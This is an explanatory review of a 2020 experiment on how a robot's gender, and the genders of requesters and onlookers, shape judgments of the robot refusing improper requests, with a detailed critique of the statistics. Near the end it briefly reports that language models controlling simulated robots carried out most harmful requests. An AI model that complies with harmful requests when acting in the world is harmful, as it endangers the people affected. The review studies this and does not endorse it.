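# Robot Gender and the Refusal of Commands: The 2020 Experiment by Jackson, Williams and Smith

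## Why the wording of a robot's refusal matters, and why gender might change it

Robotic noncompliance, or command rejection, is a robot's spoken refusal of, or challenge to, a person's request. In *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (2020), Jackson, Williams and Smith of the Colorado School of Mines investigated whether people judge such a refusal differently depending on the robot's apparent gender, the gender of the person making the request, or the gender of the person watching. They showed online participants videos of a small humanoid robot turning down improper requests and asked them to rate how likeable, harsh, direct and polite it seemed.

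In *Agency and Influence*, the doctoral dissertation that includes the study as a chapter, Jackson (2022) holds that a robot with any capacity for moral reasoning should not carry out commands that would require it to act immorally. The experiments assume this premise and examine how the robot should phrase its refusal.

Jackson also expects moral refusals to become more common. A robot with few abilities refuses mostly because it cannot do what someone wants. As its abilities grow, such refusals become rarer, and there are more things it could do but should not. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) gives the fullest version of the argument. It points out that developers want to put robots into eldercare, childcare, mental health treatment and military operations, where misbehaviour has serious consequences, and that some users will give bad commands out of ignorance,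 malice or curiosity. The paper gives no counts of real refusals, but its argument is hard to reject unless designers keep robots' abilities narrow.

They argue that wording matters because a robot's refusal can be too harsh or too gentle. If the robot rebukes someone rudely, it may lose the trust and esteem of the people it works with, even when it is right about the moral point. If it responds too gently to a flagrant wrong, it may seem to approve of the wrong while declining to take part. Some experimental evidence supports the second concern. Jackson reports that when a robot only asked a clarifying question about an immoral and ambiguous command, people thought it was willing to comply, and then applied the relevant moral norm less strictly themselves. For a similar reason, the 2019 paper suggests that a robot should sometimes cite morality even when it could truthfully say it is unable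 to comply, since saying only "I can't" leaves the request looking acceptable.

### Face and face threat

The researchers describe what makes one refusal gentler than another using politeness theory, whose standard statement is *Politeness* (1987) by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. The theory centers on face, the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. Positive face is a person's wish that others approve of who they are and what they want, and negative face is their claim to act freely and without imposition. An utterance that damages either carries a face threat, and the size of the threat depends on the difference in power between speaker and listener, the social distance between them, and the size of the imposition.

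A command threatens the negative face of whoever receives it, because it presses on their freedom to do something else. A moral refusal threatens the requester's positive face, because it expresses disapproval of what they want. If someone asks a robot to look inside another person's wallet and the robot answers that this would be wrong, it is criticizing the wish behind the request as well as declining to help. Speakers can soften such a refusal by being indirect. "Are you sure you should be asking me that?" is still a reproach, but phrasing it as a question leaves the requester some room to back down.

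In principle, a command also threatens the face of the robot receiving it. Jackson and colleagues consider only the threat to the human, on the ground that robots have no face needs. This simplification makes research on people harder to apply. Johnson, Roloff and Riffee (2004), who studied refusals between humans, found that the threat to a requester depends partly on how willing and able the refuser claims to be. When refusers express little willingness, the more able they say they are, the smaller the threat to the requester's positive face. A person who objects on moral grounds is usually able but unwilling. For a robot whose programming prevents it from acting immorally, unwillingness and inability are hard to tell apart, so it is unclear how the human findings apply.

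### The 2019 experiment with Pepper

In 2019, Jackson and colleagues set out to test the principle of proportionality, which holds that the face threat of a refusal should match how severely the request violates a norm. They recruited 60 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped two who failed an attention check, leaving 58 participants (35 men and 23 women).

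Participants first watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank Robotics, teaching two students to play the board game Battleship. They rated how likeable, polite and direct it was. In the next videos, one student left the room to take a phone call, and the other asked Pepper for something improper. The mild request was for a hint about how to win, and the severe one was to check whether there was money in the absent player's wallet. In the low-threat reply, Pepper asked whether the student was sure about making such a request. In the high-threat reply, it rebuked the student, as in "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"

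Every participant saw all four pairings of request and reply, in one of four balanced orders, and rated the robot after each on scales from 0 to 100. On the scales for harshness, politeness and directness, 50 meant "about right", with "not enough" below it and "too much" above. For likeability, the researchers calculated gain scores by subtracting each participant's rating before any refusal from their rating after a refusal.

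They reported the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under a rival hypothesis, so a value of 5 means the data are five times as likely under the first. As a rule of thumb, van Doorn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2020), in *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis*, treat values between 1 and 3 as weak evidence, between 3 and 10 as moderate and above 10 as strong. They warn that a Bayes factor does not give the odds that a hypothesis is true, which also depend on how plausible it was beforehand.

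Participants found the rebuke too harsh when Pepper gave it in reply to the request for a hint, with a Bayes factor of about 88,850. This was also the only pairing that clearly made the robot less likeable (Bayes factor about 96), although average likeability fell a little in all four. Participants rated the mild question as not harsh enough in reply to the wallet request, but the Bayes factor was only about 2.7. Evidence that the matched replies were about right was also weak, with Bayes factors of 1.4 for the question after the hint request and just under 3 for the rebuke after the wallet request.

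The experiment gives strong evidence for one part of proportionality, that a robot should not scold people over small things, and much weaker evidence for the other, that it must speak sternly about large ones. Jackson and colleagues similarly concluded that designers who are unsure should err towards the lower face threat. In the statistical model that best fitted the harshness ratings, the request and the reply had separate effects. The rebuke always seemed harsher than the question, and any reply seemed less harsh after the wallet request. These effects roughly cancel when the reply matches the request, so matched pairs are rated near the middle of the scale.

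The politeness and directness ratings are less clear. Participants thought Pepper too polite (about 60) and too direct (also about 60) before it had refused anything. After the mild reply to the wallet request, politeness rose to about 67. The evidence that this was too high was overwhelming, but more than half of the excess had been there from the start. Oddly, the rebuke over the hint, which was the worst pairing for harshness, brought politeness down to roughly the right level. The directness results did not directly support proportionality, and the authors acknowledged that the measure might be flawed. Because the experiment used only one example of each kind of request and reply, it also cannot separate the effect of severity from that of other differences between the hint and wallet requests.

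The 2019 study also used only one robot, Pepper. Jackson and colleagues later called the neglect of gender in this work an oversight, because Pepper is implicitly feminine. Its voice sounds female, and they describe its body as having a narrow waist, a wide hip joint and a skirt-like lower half. If people expect gentler speech from a feminine robot, some of the penalty for that rebuke may have come from Pepper's apparent gender, and a masculine robot might have been penalized less. The study could not test this without a second robot for comparison.

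### Reasons to expect a gender effect

Older linguistic research held that women are generally more polite or deferential than men. More recent work has moved away from that claim and towards the expectations of listeners. Mills (2005), in *Gender and impoliteness*, argues that gender and impoliteness are both things that people work out in the course of an interaction. Much research shows women being competitive in conversation, she notes, so the idea that women are simply "nicer" does not hold up. But the stereotype of femininity is still built around supportive and cooperative behaviour, and listeners who judge women against it may hear assertiveness as impoliteness. In their reading of this literature, Jackson and colleagues give the example of women in male-dominated workplaces who adopt a direct, interrupting style to fit in, and whose colleagues then find the style inappropriate for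 a woman. A rebuke is about as direct as speech gets. (The 2020 experiment had no scale for assertiveness itself. Directness and harshness are its nearest measures.)

The best available estimate of the penalty among humans comes from a meta-analysis that the 2020 paper does not cite. *The subtle suspension of backlash* (Melissa Williams and Tiedens, 2016) pooled studies of how people evaluate men and women who behave dominantly. Dominance hurt women's likeability more than men's, but only slightly, by 0.19 standard deviations. The penalty was 0.28 for explicit dominance, such as direct demands, and there was essentially none for implicit dominance, such as eye contact (0.03, in women's favour). Ratings of competence showed almost no gender difference. Stanford's business school, which publicised the research, gave an expansive posture as an example of implicit dominance, and a direct command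 or a wagging finger as examples of explicit dominance (Stanford GSB, 2015).

Applied to robots, these numbers suggest that a female-presenting robot would lose likeability, mainly for the open rebuke. The hinting question is harder to classify because it voices disapproval, but indirectly. The effect would probably be modest, and a study with about a hundred participants could easily miss it.

All this assumes that people apply gender stereotypes to machines. The classic evidence is an experiment by Nass, Moon and Green (1997), in which 40 people used talking computers whose voices were the only cue to gender. The researchers tested three stereotypes and found stereotyped responses for all three, even though they did not deceive anyone about where the voices came from. The finding most relevant to a robot's refusal, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, is that people thought socially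 dominant behaviour less friendly from a female-voiced computer than from a male-voiced one. People also gave more weight to evaluations in a male voice. There was weaker evidence that they expected the female voice to know more about love and relationships and the male voice to know more about computers.

A 2024 study casts doubt on that last result. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, Jones and Zellou reported an updated version of the experiment with 85 students at the University of California, Davis, using a tutoring app and modern synthetic voices. The gender of the voice made no difference to what the students remembered or to how competent, knowledgeable, likeable or helpful they found the tutor. The students did respond to other social cues, rating voices with a Spanish accent lower on most of these qualities. The tutor only recited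 facts, so the study did not test responses to dominant speech, but it weakens the general claim that any hint of gender in a machine will trigger the matching stereotype.

Studies of physical robots had mixed results. Eyssel and Hegel (2012) found that hair length alone changed how people saw a robot. People considered a short-haired robot more agentic, meaning more capable of taking charge, and a long-haired one more communal. This fits the idea that a stern robot should look male. However, Siegel, Breazeal and Norton (2009) found that men were more likely to donate money when a female-presenting robot asked, and that people tended to rate a robot of the opposite sex as more credible and trustworthy. This suggests that the gender of the person judging might matter as much as the robot's.

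From this material Jackson and colleagues drew three hypotheses:

- People will view female-presenting robots less favourably than male-presenting robots when they refuse commands.
- Male participants will view the refusing robot less favourably than female participants will.
- People will view the robot less favourably when it refuses a man than when it refuses a woman.

The first hypothesis has the most support, since research on human speech and the 1997 computer experiment both support it. The other two rest on a general association of masculinity with power and on research linking masculinity to a sense of entitlement, some of it about the wages men believe they deserve. The reasoning seems to be that a refusal is more offensive when people think men are owed compliance. All three hypotheses are simpler than the theory they come from. Each predicts that one gender will fare worse regardless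 of context, whereas in Mills's account the same words can be acceptable or rude depending on who says them, to whom and in what company.

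## How the experiment was built

The 2020 experiment reused the Battleship scenario from the Pepper study, with a different robot and with gender as a variable. Jackson and colleagues again recruited participants through Mechanical Turk.

### What one participant saw

A woman in the group that saw a female-presenting robot and a male requester, for example, first gave her consent, age and gender. She then answered questions about a ten-second test clip to confirm that her sound and picture worked. Next, she watched a video of about a minute in which a man and a woman enter a room and Nao, a small humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics, teaches them to play Battleship. Each player hides a fleet from the other, which makes cheating possible, and the rules are simple enough for a robot to explain. After the video, she rated how likeable, polite and direct the robot seemed.

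Then, as in the Pepper study, one player leaves to take a call and the other turns to the robot. Here the woman leaves and the man makes the request. His mild request is "can you give me a hint about how to win this game?" In the severe one, he points out the woman's wallet on the table and asks, "Can you check to see if there's any money in it?" The robot replies either with a question, "Are you sure that you should be asking me to do that?", or with a rebuke, "You shouldn't ask me to do that. It's wrong!" The man does not react. Participants rated the robot again, this time for harshness as well, and repeated this until they had seen all four pairings of request and reply.

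| | Question (low face threat) | Rebuke (high face threat) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint (low severity)** | Reply matches request | Reply too strong |
| **Wallet (high severity)** | Reply too weak | Reply matches request |

The entries in the table are as expected from proportionality. The robot used the same words after both requests, which improves on the Pepper study, where the rebuke named what the requester wanted.

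Jackson and colleagues treat both replies as command rejections, although neither contains an explicit "no". The rebuke leaves little doubt, but a participant could hear the question as a request for confirmation, after which the robot might go ahead. The published procedure doesn't describe the robot doing anything afterward that would settle this. The two replies therefore differ in how clearly they refuse as well as in how much they threaten face. A participant who finds the question too soft after the wallet request may want a sterner tone, or may simply want the robot to refuse.

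The label "low severity" is also relative. In earlier unpublished experiments, the researchers showed people the requests without the replies. People's ratings of the hint request were spread roughly evenly from impermissible to permissible, and on average they considered it a moderately severe violation. They judged the wallet request much more harshly. Some participants in the main study probably saw nothing wrong with asking for a hint, so any reproach would have seemed out of place to them.

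The participants were also onlookers, watching the robot criticize someone else who showed neither embarrassment nor annoyance. This setup kept the scene the same across conditions, but it means the ratings measure how a bystander judges a robot that threatens another person's face. Someone the robot had just rebuked might react more strongly or differently. Video was a practical choice because a scene this elaborate is hard to stage live, as Perugia and Lisy (2022) point out in *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, a review of 35 papers on gendered humanoid robots. About two-thirds of those papers nevertheless used a physically present robot.

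### Five factors, and one that came along with them

The experiment had five factors with two levels each. Robot gender, requester gender and participant gender varied between participants. Each person saw only Bob or only Alice, and the same player made all the requests. Norm violation severity and face threat varied within participants, so everyone saw all four combinations of the two. The researchers could randomly assign people to a robot and a requester but not to a gender, so any difference between men's and women's ratings could come from something else that differs between the two groups, such as experience with robots.

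Jackson and colleagues showed everyone all four pairings because, in earlier work, they had found it hard to interpret answers to questions such as "how harsh was the robot?" when people had nothing to compare it with. Seeing several refusals gives people a point of reference, but it also makes the contrasts between the videos conspicuous. The ratings may therefore exaggerate differences that a person who saw only one refusal would hardly notice.

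The order of the videos might also matter, since a rebuke could sound milder to someone who has just heard another. The researchers therefore used a Latin square, a set of four orders in which each video appears once in each position. With similar numbers of people in each order, no pairing gains an overall advantage from its position.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the requester's gender from those of the victim's, and the Latin square does not fix this. The scene had one man and one woman. Whoever stayed in the room made the request about the absent player's wallet, so the requester and the victim were always of different genders. The script printed in the paper has "[his / her] wallet" at this point. This limitation is inferred from the published procedure, and the authors do not list it.

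Because the requester and the victim always differed in gender, results about requesters can be explained in two ways. If participants want a robot to be firmer with a man, they may hold men to a stricter standard, or they may be more protective of the woman whose wallet he wants to inspect. Similarly, in this design, a preference for robots that share the requester's gender is also a preference for robots whose gender differs from the victim's. Adding scenes with two men and with two women would have separated the two explanations. Using several actors would also have helped, because with one man and one woman, a difference in how they delivered their lines could be mistaken for an effect of gender.

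### Making Nao male or female

The researchers signalled the robot's gender with three cues. The players greeted it as Bob or Alice, it spoke in a male or female synthetic voice, and its subtitles were blue or pink. The researchers chose Nao because they thought its body was less clearly gendered than Pepper's. Nao is also much smaller, at 58 centimetres against Pepper's 122, so a difference between the two studies' results could come from size rather than gender.

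Jackson, Williams and Smith report no test of their belief that Nao's body is neutral, and other research gives some reason to doubt it. *The Shape of Our Bias*, a study of the humanoid robots in the large ABOT database, found that people saw the vast majority as neutral or masculine. Features such as legs and a torso led people to see a robot as masculine, while eyelashes and clothing led them to see it as feminine. Nao has legs and a torso but no eyelashes or clothes. In *Exploring Gender-Expansive Categorization Options for Robots*, Seaborn, Pennefather and Kotani (2022) asked 55 people to categorize pictures of four robots. Most placed one of them, a childlike humanoid without gender markers, near the masculine end of the scale.

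Dennler, Kian and colleagues (2024) found in *Designing Robot Identity* that participants tended to see Quori, a robot whose body was meant to be gender-neutral, as feminine even without clothes. If people already see Nao as somewhat masculine, Bob's name and voice match its body while Alice's conflict with it, and the experiment would be comparing a consistent robot with a slightly incongruous one.

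Jackson and colleagues do not report a manipulation check, which would have asked participants whether they saw Bob as male and Alice as female. They did end with an attention check, but it only asked participants to pick out the robot they had seen from four pictures. Perugia and Lisy list this study among 13 that made no manipulation check, compared with 19 that tested perceived gender statistically and three that asked about it without a statistical test.

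The cues probably worked, at least on average. Of the 19 studies that ran a statistical test, 15 fully succeeded in making people see the intended gender. These included experiments by Kraus and colleagues, Kuchenbrandt and colleagues, and Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel, all of which gave a Nao a gendered name and voice. But cues can pass such a test even if the impression they create is weak. Perugia and Lisy note that average ratings were seldom near the ends of the scale, and that people had more trouble recognizing female robots than male ones. In the 2020 study, a weak impression of Alice as female would tend to shrink any real effect of robot gender.

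Without a check, readers also cannot know whether men and women perceived the robot's gender the same way. In *The Shape of Our Bias*, men rated humanoid robots as more feminine than women did. If that happened here, an apparent difference in how men and women judged a female robot's refusal might partly reflect how female the robot seemed to them.

Another difficulty is that each gender had only one voice. A voice also conveys age, accent and personality, so two ready-made voices are likely to differ in more than gender. If Alice's voice sounded sharper than Bob's, for instance, its rebuke would sound sharper too. One way round this is to alter the pitch of a single voice. Dennler and colleagues did this with six adult voices from Amazon's Polly speech service, shifting their pitch by up to three semitones in either direction. This changed the perceived gender of one voice, Kendra. On a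 scale from −3 (masculine) to +3 (feminine), its average rating rose from −0.97 in the lowest pitch range to 2.27 in the highest, with no significant change in how clear or realistic it sounded. Jackson and colleagues could have used a voice like this, or several voices for each gender, to show that an effect did not depend on one recording.

### Measures and sample

The researchers measured likeability with the five-question scale from the Godspeed questionnaires, which Seaborn and colleagues describe as well validated and common in research on human-robot interaction. They used one seven-point item each for harshness, directness and politeness. As on the Pepper study's scales, the best score was the middle one, here a 4 for "appropriate".

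On these items, participants judge whether the robot's response fits the situation. This suits a study of proportionality, but it mixes how harsh a response seems with how much harshness is acceptable. A participant who rates Alice's rebuke as too harsh may have heard it as harsher than Bob's, or may have heard the same harshness and thought it less acceptable from a female robot. Both explanations are consistent with the theory about gender and politeness, and the ratings don't show which one occurred. A single question is also usually a noisier measure than an average of five.

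The researchers recruited 120 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 118 (54 women and 64 men). They excluded one person who failed the attention check. They also excluded one nonbinary participant, explaining that one person's answers could not tell them anything meaningful about nonbinary people's perceptions and that a study focused on nonbinary identities was beyond their scope. The participants were between 21 and 69 years old, with an average age of about 37. This age range is wider than in much of the field, where most samples consist of young adults, presumably students. Each participant received $1.01.

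The two robots, two requesters and two participant genders divide the sample into eight groups of about 15 people. Each participant gave four sets of ratings, so the study could compare requests and replies fairly precisely. Comparisons of gender are less precise because they depend on differences between separate groups of people.

### How to read the statistics

The researchers analysed likeability, directness and politeness as gain scores. A participant who rates the robot's likeability 4.0 after the introduction and 3.4 after a refusal has a gain of −0.6, as does one who goes from 3.0 to 2.4. The score therefore removes differences in how much people like robots in general. It also removes any overall preference for Bob or Alice, since participants already knew the robot's name and voice when they gave their baseline ratings. The researchers didn't calculate a gain score for harshness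 because they thought it made sense to ask about harshness only for a particular reply.

A main effect is the average effect of one factor across all levels of the others, while an interaction effect means that the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question leaves both robots' likeability unchanged, while the rebuke lowers Bob's by 0.2 points and Alice's by 0.8. The rebuke then lowers likeability by an average of 0.5 points across the two robots, which is a main effect of face threat. Across the two replies, likeability falls by an average of 0.4 points for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, which is a main effect of robot gender. There is also an interaction, because Alice does worse than Bob only after the rebuke, which lowers her likeability by 0.6 points more than his.

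Jackson and colleagues called an effect significant when its p-value was below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least as large as the observed one if there were really no effect. With five factors, there are 31 effects to test for each measure: five main effects and 26 interactions between two or more factors. If none of these effects were real, about six across the four measures would still pass the threshold by chance, on average. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many comparisons, to the follow-up tests between particular conditions. They report no such correction for the 31 effects.

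The Pepper study had used Bayes factors instead. Jackson and colleagues write that doing so again would have had many advantages, but that a full Bayesian analysis with five factors needed more computation than the hardware of the time could handle. The usual method compares every possible combination of main effects and interactions, including an interaction only when its simpler components are also present. The number of models to compare rises from five with two factors to more than 7,500 with five. A Bayesian analysis restricted to a few effects chosen in advance would have needed much less computation. The change matters most for results that are not significant, because a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent, whereas a p-value above 0.05 may mean only that the groups were too small to detect it.

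## What the participants reported, and how strong the evidence is

The clearest results, which don't involve gender, are that how wrong the request was and how sternly the robot replied both strongly affected how harsh the robot seemed. The rebuke seemed harsher than the question, and either reply seemed harsher after the hint request than after the wallet request. Jackson and colleagues tested these effects with analysis of variance (ANOVA), which gives each effect an F statistic. F compares the variation that an effect accounts for with the leftover variation between ratings, and it should be around 1 if the effect does not exist. F was 74.4 for the severity of the request's norm violation and 26.8 for the face threat of the robot's reply, both with p-values below 0.001.

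Participants judged the rebuke too harsh after the hint request and the question not harsh enough after the wallet request (p < 0.001 for each). Their ratings of the matched replies did not differ significantly from "appropriate". The Pepper study had provided only weak evidence that a mild reply to a serious request is not harsh enough, so the new result considerably strengthens that part of the case for proportionality. Some participants, though, may only have wanted a clearer refusal, not a harsher one.

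Directness and politeness followed the same pattern, with F values between 25 and 54 for the effects of severity and face threat. Participants found the rebuke more direct and less polite than the question. They also found the robot more direct and less polite when it replied to the hint request. Since the robot's words were the same after both requests, these ratings must reflect the request it was answering as well as the wording.

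### Likeability

The most complicated result was for likeability, where all five factors interacted (p = 0.008), so the effect of any one factor depended on the combination of the other four. Averages can mislead in such a case, because opposite reactions from men and women, for example, could cancel out. Jackson and colleagues therefore analysed men's and women's ratings separately and did not report the simpler effects for the whole sample. This is a reasonable choice, but readers never learn whether participants as a whole liked the female robot less than the male one after a refusal, which would have been the most direct test of the first hypothesis.

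The 64 men liked the male robot more after it gave a rebuke and the female robot less, a significant interaction between rebuke and robot gender (p = 0.002). This is the study's best evidence of a penalty for a stern female robot, but none of the follow-up comparisons between pairs of conditions was significant.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching from the question to the rebuke raises Bob's likeability among men by 0.2 points and lowers Alice's by 0.3. Each change may be too small to distinguish from zero, even if the 0.5-point difference between them is not. That would be evidence that men reacted differently to the two robots' rebukes, but not that they liked Alice less than Bob after a rebuke, or that the rebuke made Alice less likeable than the question did.

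An initial preference for Bob or Alice cannot by itself explain this result, because the result depends on the difference between two gain scores from the same person, and the baseline rating cancels out of that difference. It is less clear that the reaction is specific to men. An effect in men's ratings but not in women's does not establish that the two groups differ. That takes a direct comparison, which Jackson and colleagues do not report for this effect.

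Men's ratings also contained an interaction between severity, requester gender and robot gender, which only just reached significance (p = 0.046). Jackson and colleagues take it to mean that men preferred a male robot refusing a man's severe request, and disliked a female robot refusing a woman's mild one. Three follow-up comparisons were significant:

| Higher likeability gain | Lower likeability gain | p | What differs |
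|---|---|---|---|
| Male robot, male requester, wallet | Female robot, female requester, hint | 0.001 | Robot gender, requester gender, severity |
| Male robot, male requester, wallet | Male robot, female requester, hint | 0.005 | Requester gender, severity |
| Female robot, female requester, wallet | Female robot, female requester, hint | 0.014 | Severity only |

All three of these comparisons compare a wallet request with a hint request, so none isolates the effect of the robot's gender. Severity itself had a strong effect on men's ratings (p < 0.001) and could account for much of the difference in the first two rows.

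The evidence about the requester's gender is less confounded. Men generally liked the robot more when it refused a man (p = 0.008). Among the separate comparisons, the difference was significant only for the male robot refusing the wallet request (p = 0.007). That comparison holds the robot and the request constant, but the victim's gender still changes along with the requester's.

The 54 women's ratings showed a four-way interaction (p = 0.008), so Jackson and colleagues divided them again by the robot's reply. When the robot asked its question, women preferred refusals in which the robot and the requester shared a gender (p = 0.031). They showed a similar preference when the robot gave a rebuke, but it was weaker if the request was severe (p = 0.013 for the three-way interaction). Women also preferred rebukes about the wallet to rebukes about the hint, except when the robot and requester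 were both male, where the request made no difference. As with the men, no pairwise comparison confirmed the preference for matching genders.

Each combination of robot and requester had only about 16 men and 13 or 14 women, so a few people with unusual reactions could noticeably shift an average.

### Harshness, directness and politeness

Participants tended to find a robot of their own gender less harsh than one of the other gender (p = 0.007), although no two groups differed significantly. They also found the robot less harsh when the requester was a man, but only for the wallet request (p = 0.030 for the interaction).

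In a follow-up test, that last difference is significant at the 0.05 level with the Holm correction for multiple comparisons but not with the Bonferroni correction. Jackson and colleagues report p-values of 0.033 and 0.100, respectively. Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons, while Holm multiplies the smallest by that number, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Holm's method still controls the risk of false positives and misses fewer real effects, as Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2015) explain in *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA*.

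The two values fit an uncorrected p-value of about 0.017 that was the fifth smallest of six comparisons. Bonferroni would then multiply it by six and Holm by two. The four comparisons with smaller p-values were probably those between the hint and wallet requests, which differed greatly. If so, the gender difference is significant partly because the severity effect is so strong. Cramer and colleagues mention this as an odd feature of the method. This does not invalidate the Holm result, but the evidence is marginal.

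Directness was the only measure on which Jackson and colleagues report an overall effect of robot gender for refusals in the whole sample. The gain score was higher for the female robot (p = 0.044). Participants already considered the female robot less direct than the male one before any refusal (p = 0.028), which offers a simpler explanation than a refusal sounding more direct from a female robot.

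Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Bob's baseline rating for directness is 4.9 and Alice's is 4.5, and that participants then rate both robots' refusals 4.3 on average. Bob's gain is −0.6 and Alice's is −0.2, so Alice's gain is 0.4 points higher even though the refusals were rated the same. The effect on gain scores could therefore come entirely from the difference in baseline ratings.

One way to check is to compare the ratings after the refusals while adjusting statistically for the baseline. Jackson did this in a later study of how robots should answer sexist abuse, and the adjusted analysis agreed with the gain scores. The 2020 paper includes no such check. The directness result does not count against the female robot, because participants thought the male robot too direct at first but not when it refused, while they rated the female robot closer to the appropriate level throughout.

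The strongest gender effect in the whole sample was that participants thought the robot too polite when it refused a man (p = 0.002). Baselines are less of a worry here, because participants gave their first ratings before they knew who would make the request, so only chance could have made the two requester groups' baselines differ.

### What became of the hypotheses

Jackson and colleagues consider their first hypothesis, that people would view a refusing robot less favourably if it was female, "roughly supported". The support comes mainly from men's reactions to rebukes. Jackson and colleagues report no overall effect of robot gender on harshness or politeness, and women's likeability ratings depended on whether the robot's gender matched the requester's. Perugia and Lisy write that the interactions seem to favour male robots that reject commands, which describes the men's ratings better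 than the women's.

Jackson and colleagues found no support for their second hypothesis, that men would view the refusing robot less favourably than women would. Their third hypothesis was that people would view the robot less favourably when it refused a man, and they found roughly the opposite. They conclude that people viewed robots that threatened a man's face (his public self-image) more favourably on politeness and harshness.

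"More favourably" needs some care, because the best score on both scales is the middle one, so being too polite to men also counts against a robot. The ratings suggest that participants would have accepted a sterner refusal of a man, not that they admired the refusal they saw. Men's likeability ratings are the better evidence of a preference for robots that refuse men.

### Two explanations

Jackson and colleagues offer two explanations, the first based on stereotypes. People tend to see women as nicer than men, so a female robot that rebukes someone breaks an expectation. People also more readily see men as responsible for wrongdoing and women as deserving protection, so rebuking a man seems more fitting than rebuking a woman.

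The 2020 paper could cite only a doctoral dissertation and an undated manuscript for the point about responsibility. Graso and Reynolds (2024), in *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm*, review stronger evidence. In one experiment, participants considered scenarios that didn't specify the victim's gender, and more often remembered the victim as female. In another, participants watched animated triangles interact. The more they saw a triangle as the perpetrator, the more likely they were to classify it as male. These experiments support the general premise, but they didn't test how people judge a rebuke. They also can't show whether participants in the robot study were blaming the man or protecting the woman, since a male requester always came with a female victim.

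The stereotype explanation fits the politeness result, men's preference for refusals of men, and men's reactions to the two robots' rebukes, but it fits the harshness result less well. If people expect a female robot to be nice, its rebuke should seem harsher than appropriate, which is what the harshness scale measures. Yet Jackson and colleagues report no effect of robot gender on harshness, either alone or in combination with face threat. The explanation also doesn't account for women's preference for matching genders, since it predicts that a female robot refusing a woman should do worst.

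The second explanation is that robots do better when their gender matches the gender of the people around them. Jackson and colleagues connect this with in-group bias, citing *Gender differences in automatic in-group bias* (Rudman and Goodwin, 2004), whose four experiments confirmed that women automatically favour their own gender much more strongly than men do. In-group bias fits the harshness result well, since participants were more lenient towards a robot of their own gender.

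Favouring one's own gender explains women's likeability ratings less well. A woman who simply favoured her own gender should most like a female robot that refuses a man, and least like a male robot that refuses a woman. Women instead preferred the robot and requester to have the same gender, including when both were male. Jackson and colleagues suggest that women may be more critical of a robot that threatens the face of someone outside its gender group. That is a different explanation and needs its own evidence.

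The explanations also conflict when a female robot refuses a woman, since the first predicts disapproval and the second approval. Together they can fit many possible results, especially if one applies to men and the other to women. Neither follows from the original hypotheses, which predicted that matching genders would bring no benefit and that refusals of men would be received badly. Testing the explanations fairly would require new data.

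### How many gender effects chance would produce

Five factors generate 31 effects for each measure, and 28 of them involve gender. The other three are severity, face threat and the interaction between them. Harshness, directness and politeness therefore have 84 gender effects in total. Likeability is hard to include in the count because Jackson and colleagues report only the five-way interaction from its full analysis. If none of the 84 effects were real, about 4.2 would still have p-values below 0.05 on average, and Jackson and colleagues report four.

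Cramer and colleagues say many psychologists overlook this problem. When no effect is real and the tests are independent, an analysis with two factors has a 14% chance of at least one false positive. The chance is about 30% with three factors and 54% with four, and the same formula gives about 80% with five. Of the 819 articles they examined from six leading psychology journals, nearly half used this type of analysis. Only about 1% of those corrected for the number of effects, so Jackson and colleagues were following common practice.

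Correcting for 31 tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0016. None of the gender effects from the full analyses meets this threshold, including the five-way interaction for likeability. The main effects of severity and face threat on the other three measures meet it easily.

The case against the gender results is not conclusive, though. Two of the four p-values, those for politeness and for the match between participant and robot, are below 0.01. Chance alone would produce only about 0.8 such values on average across the 84 tests, but two or more would still occur about one time in five if the tests were independent and no effect were real.

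The politeness effect comes closest to passing the strict correction, but it does pass the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Cramer and colleagues also describe. This procedure limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of having any. The gender effects on harshness and directness fail both tests.

Cramer and colleagues also argue that researchers who specify their hypotheses in advance need to correct only for tests of those hypotheses. Jackson and colleagues had three, each about a main effect of gender. Correcting for three tests on each measure gives a significance threshold of about 0.017, which the politeness effect meets but the directness effect does not. Jackson and colleagues, however, read the politeness effect as contrary to their third hypothesis.

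This count excludes men's reaction to rebukes because that result comes from the separate analysis of men. With a p-value of 0.002, it remains significant after correction for the 15 effects in that analysis, but narrowly misses significance after correction for the 30 effects in the men's and women's analyses combined.

The sample was also small. In research on people, the likeability penalty for explicitly dominant women was about 0.28 standard deviations. With about 59 participants for each robot, a simple comparison would detect a difference of that size only about one time in three.

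Interactions are often even harder to detect. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, calculates that figure for an interaction that is half as large as the main effect and whose estimate has twice the standard error. The ratio depends on the kind of interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes effects that reverse from those that only weaken. A reversal, like the one in men's ratings of the two robots, can be large enough to detect with far fewer participants.

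Small studies that do find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. *Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022) describes a team of robot researchers who doubted their own 42-person experiment and repeated it with 140, 200 and 396 people. All three attempts failed to reproduce most of the original results. Jackson and colleagues had 118 participants, while three meta-analyses of the field found average samples between 28 and 48. However, they divided those participants into eight groups.

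Jackson and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory, early work on robot gender. On the central question, they claim only that refusals "may" be better received from a male robot.

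## What later research adds, and how refusals might be designed

A designer whose robot may have to refuse people must decide how to fit its wording to the request, what gender, if any, to give it, and how many gender cues to remove. The designer must also decide whether a female-presenting robot should push back against abuse and whether a robot should speak differently to men and women. Research since 2020 bears on all of these choices, although much of it concerns situations other than refused commands. The wording of a refusal matters only if the robot refuses. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) found in October that seven leading language models refused 73% of harmful requests in text but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot.

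### Matching the wording to the request

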